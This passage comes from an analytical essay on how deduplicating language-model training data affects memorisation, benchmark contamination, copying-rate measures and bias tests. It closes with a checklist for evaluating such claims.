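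Estimating counterfactual memorisation requires training many models. The researchers took about 2.1 million documents from each of C4, RealNews and Wikipedia, and for each corpus trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Doing this for a model of current size would take too much computation to be practical. Unusual text, such as pages in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages, scored highest, while templated text scored close to zero.

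Documents with many copies score low because models that miss one copy usually train on another. If a document has k copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the corpus, the chance that a model without x has seen at least one of the other copies is

1 − 0.75^(k − 1)

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better models predict a document when it is in their training data than when it is not. If each model trains on a random 25% of the data, a model trained without one copy of a document has a 25% chance of seeing another copy when there are two in total, and a 92% chance when there are ten. Among about 38,000 RealNews documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Tests based on generated text show more memorisation as the number of copies rises.

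Deduplication could raise a document's score while making a model less able to reproduce the document. Suppose a page has ten copies, and models predict 90% of its tokens if they were trained on it and 85% if they were trained only on the other copies. Its score is the difference, 0.05. After deduplication only one copy remains, and the figures might be 60% for models trained on it and 30% for models that were not, which gives a score of 0.30. The score has risen sixfold, although models trained on the page now predict it less accurately. These numbers are invented, but the effect is possible because the score is defined as a difference.

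On the real C4, the researchers found no significant difference between the distribution of scores before and after near-duplicate removal, and the high end barely changed. They suggest that the cleaning was too cautious, since it removed only about 3% of documents and left near-identical placeholder pages for former school pupils. Little change was also to be expected because the documents at the high end were unusual and mostly had no near-duplicates to remove. In addition, the sample held only about 0.6% of C4's documents, so if the order of the corpus is roughly random, few pairs of duplicates would both have been in the sample even before cleaning. The result is compatible with a tenfold fall in verbatim copying, because the two findings concern different texts.

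### Test sets that overlap with the training data

Perplexity and benchmark scores can mislead when the test contains text from the training corpus. Lee and colleagues found that 14.4% of RealNews validation examples and 4.6% of C4 validation examples had a near-duplicate in the training set. They then measured the perplexity of published models separately on the validation examples with and without near-duplicates. The models were Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, a collection of single news sentences, and two GROVER models, trained on RealNews.

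| Model | All examples | Near-duplicate in training | No near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL's perplexity on duplicated sentences in LM1B's validation set was less than half its perplexity on unique ones. Only about 5% of the validation sentences had a near-duplicate, but the model's overall perplexity was 8% lower than its perplexity on unique sentences. This gap may be partly because repeated text is simpler and easier to predict. The C4 comparison described earlier suggests that memorisation also contributes, since models trained without the duplicates did worse on the duplicated validation examples.

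This overlap makes deduplication look harmful. For example, a standard model and a deduplicated model might both have an average error of 3.0 per token on new text, which is a perplexity of 20.1. If 5% of the test text is in the standard model's training data and its error on that text is 2.0, its overall error is 2.95 and its perplexity 19.1. The deduplicated model then seems 5% worse. At RealNews's rate of overlap, with the same errors, it would seem about 15% worse.

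Ordinary deduplication does not remove benchmark texts from the training set, because it keeps one copy of each text. Lee and colleagues avoided this for their own validation sets by keeping the validation copy and deleting the training copy. A benchmark from another source needs a separate comparison with the training data. In the Hubble models, a single leftover copy was enough to raise some scores.

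Tests for audio models have the same problem. One of them is MMAU, on which the AudioDER filter gained 1.5 points over a random subset. In *EvA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the 1,000 MMAU questions they used with AudioSet-Strong, a set of labelled clips often used in training, and removed 149 questions whose recordings were likely duplicates. Scores then fell by 0.75 to 3.73 points across seven models and two groups of questions.

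Some of the removed questions may have been easier, and the matching rule probably removed a few recordings that were similar but not duplicates. Still, scores fell unevenly. On the sound-recognition questions, the lead of Xie and colleagues' model over its nearest rival grew from 1.6 points to 3.7. A gain of 1.5 points on the full test is smaller than that 2.1-point shift.

### The denominator

Researchers calculate copying rates with different denominators. Lee and colleagues divided the number of copied tokens by the number of tokens the model generated. Biderman and colleagues, in their study of Pythia, divided the number of sequences a model could complete by the number of sequences in its training data.

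A hypothetical corpus shows how much these measures can differ. It has a million sequences, of which 999,000 occur once and the other 1,000 are ten adverts with 100 copies each. Deduplication keeps one copy of each advert, leaving 999,010 sequences. Both models can complete the same 15,000 unique sequences from their beginnings, but only the standard model can also complete the adverts.

When the models write freely, the standard model often produces an advert. Out of a million generated tokens, it copies 18,000 from adverts and 2,000 from unique text. The deduplicated model copies 2,000, all from unique text.

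| Measure | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Copied share of generated tokens | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of its own training sequences it can complete | 1.60% | 1.50% |
| Share of all distinct sequences it can complete | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Share of the ten adverts it can complete | 100% | 0% |

All four rows describe the same two models, but the measured effect of deduplication differs between them. The first row shows a tenfold improvement, the second almost none, and the third no visible effect. The last row resembles the Moshi test, which followed a single, very frequent segment.

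The first row is the most useful for finding out how much copied text users will see, and the third for finding out how many different texts are at risk. The second row is the hardest to interpret, because each advert counts 100 times for the standard model.

The choice of denominator does not fully explain the Pythia results. Nasr and colleagues divided by generated tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, and still found slightly more copying after deduplication. Copies that deduplication missed and the extra half epoch of training remain likelier explanations for that increase.

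### Equal tokens or equal epochs

Removing duplicates shrinks a corpus, so a researcher has to decide how long to train a model on the deduplicated version. Lee and colleagues trained each C4 model for about two epochs, so those using deduplicated data trained on slightly fewer tokens. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so those using deduplicated data trained for more epochs.

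The two rules differ little when deduplication removes 2% of the tokens, but a lot when it removes half. Under the equal-token rule, shrinking a corpus from N tokens to D reduces a model's exposure to a text only if the text had more than N/D copies. When the corpus halves, the model sees a text less often only if it had three or more copies.

The rule's extra training passes also affect counterfactual memorisation. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, scores rose consistently during training for 59% of RealNews examples and fell significantly for none. That experiment ran for 60 epochs, far more than normal pretraining, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

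Whether to compare models at equal tokens or equal epochs depends on the decision at hand. A developer with a fixed computing budget will use all of it whether or not the data is deduplicated, so a comparison at equal tokens shows what that developer would get. A comparison at equal epochs isolates the effect of the copies on memorisation, but it can make deduplicated data look worse on benchmarks because the model gets less training. The LAION-400M experiment used equal epochs. Reporting results at several checkpoints would let readers make either comparison.

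### Averages and the mix of data

Studies of balance mostly rely on benchmark averages, which can change little even when the training data changes. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. If each counts equally and a model loses ten points in one, the average falls by 0.18 points, which is smaller than most differences between training runs.

Overall perplexity hides losses in the same way. If a dialect makes up 1% of the test text and deduplication raises a model's perplexity on it by 20%, perplexity on the whole test rises by only about 0.2%. The model is clearly worse for speakers of the dialect, but a developer who sees only the overall score has no reason to investigate. To detect such changes, a test has to report scores by topic, source or dialect, along with each one's share of the training corpus before and after deduplication.

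### Stereotype tests

The tests used to score bias are also unreliable. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured how far a stereotype score moves when nothing relevant has changed. Kumar scored ten open models on 362 English test items, then reworded the items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Each item offers a stereotyped and an opposite continuation. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that both continuations are equally likely under the model.

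Rewording changed the average score by only about 0.008, but individual items were much less stable. The models favoured the same continuation before and after rewording on 70% of items, and the correlation between the original and reworded items' scores was 0.48.

Small real changes are hard to detect against this noise. When Kumar added artificial shifts to the data, the procedure found a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, one of 0.04 in 70%, and one of 0.02 in 19%. Finding a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items. These detection rates come from comparing original and reworded English items, not standard and deduplicated models. Comparing two models on identically worded items avoids some of the noise, but the difference between them may still depend on the test's wording.

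A lower average bias score does not establish that a model is fairer. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the sentence pairs and strongly favours the opposite in the other half gets the ideal score of 50% on CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet. Kumar found that average scores fell towards 0.5 in translation while scores on single items stayed as far from neutral as before, because the preferences had changed pattern and partly cancelled out. Something similar could happen after deduplication.

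The content of the test items also raises doubts. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the test of the same name, reported that crowdworkers confirmed 80% of a sample of its items as valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. The comparison favours the paper's own test, but even there a fifth of the sampled items were not confirmed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found that the two tests' gender scores correlate only weakly across the same models. StereoSet's items are mostly about psychological traits and those in CrowS-Pairs about behaviour, and rebalancing the kinds of item brought the tests' results closer together. If deduplication changed the score on only one of the tests, the mix of items might be the reason.

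Using a language model as the judge introduces a different error. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 responses about stereotypes and asked four models to judge them again. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as from biased to neutral. If deduplication changed a model's spelling or punctuation, such a judge might report a change in bias where there was none.

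### A checklist for deduplication claims

- Find the matching rule: exact or approximate, and over how many tokens. Be wary if the team used the same rule to clean the data and to test the model.
- See what the prompt contained. No prompt, unrelated text and the true beginning of a training text are three different tests.
- Look at the denominator, and recalculate with another one if the paper gives the counts.
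- Compare how many tokens and how many epochs each model trained on, and how much the corpus shrank.
- Check how many copies the tested texts had before cleaning, and whether anyone counted altered copies afterwards.
- Make sure that the test data has no near-duplicates in either model's training set.
- For balance, look for shares and scores by topic, source and group.
- For bias, expect several training runs per corpus and at least two tests, with results for separate groups.
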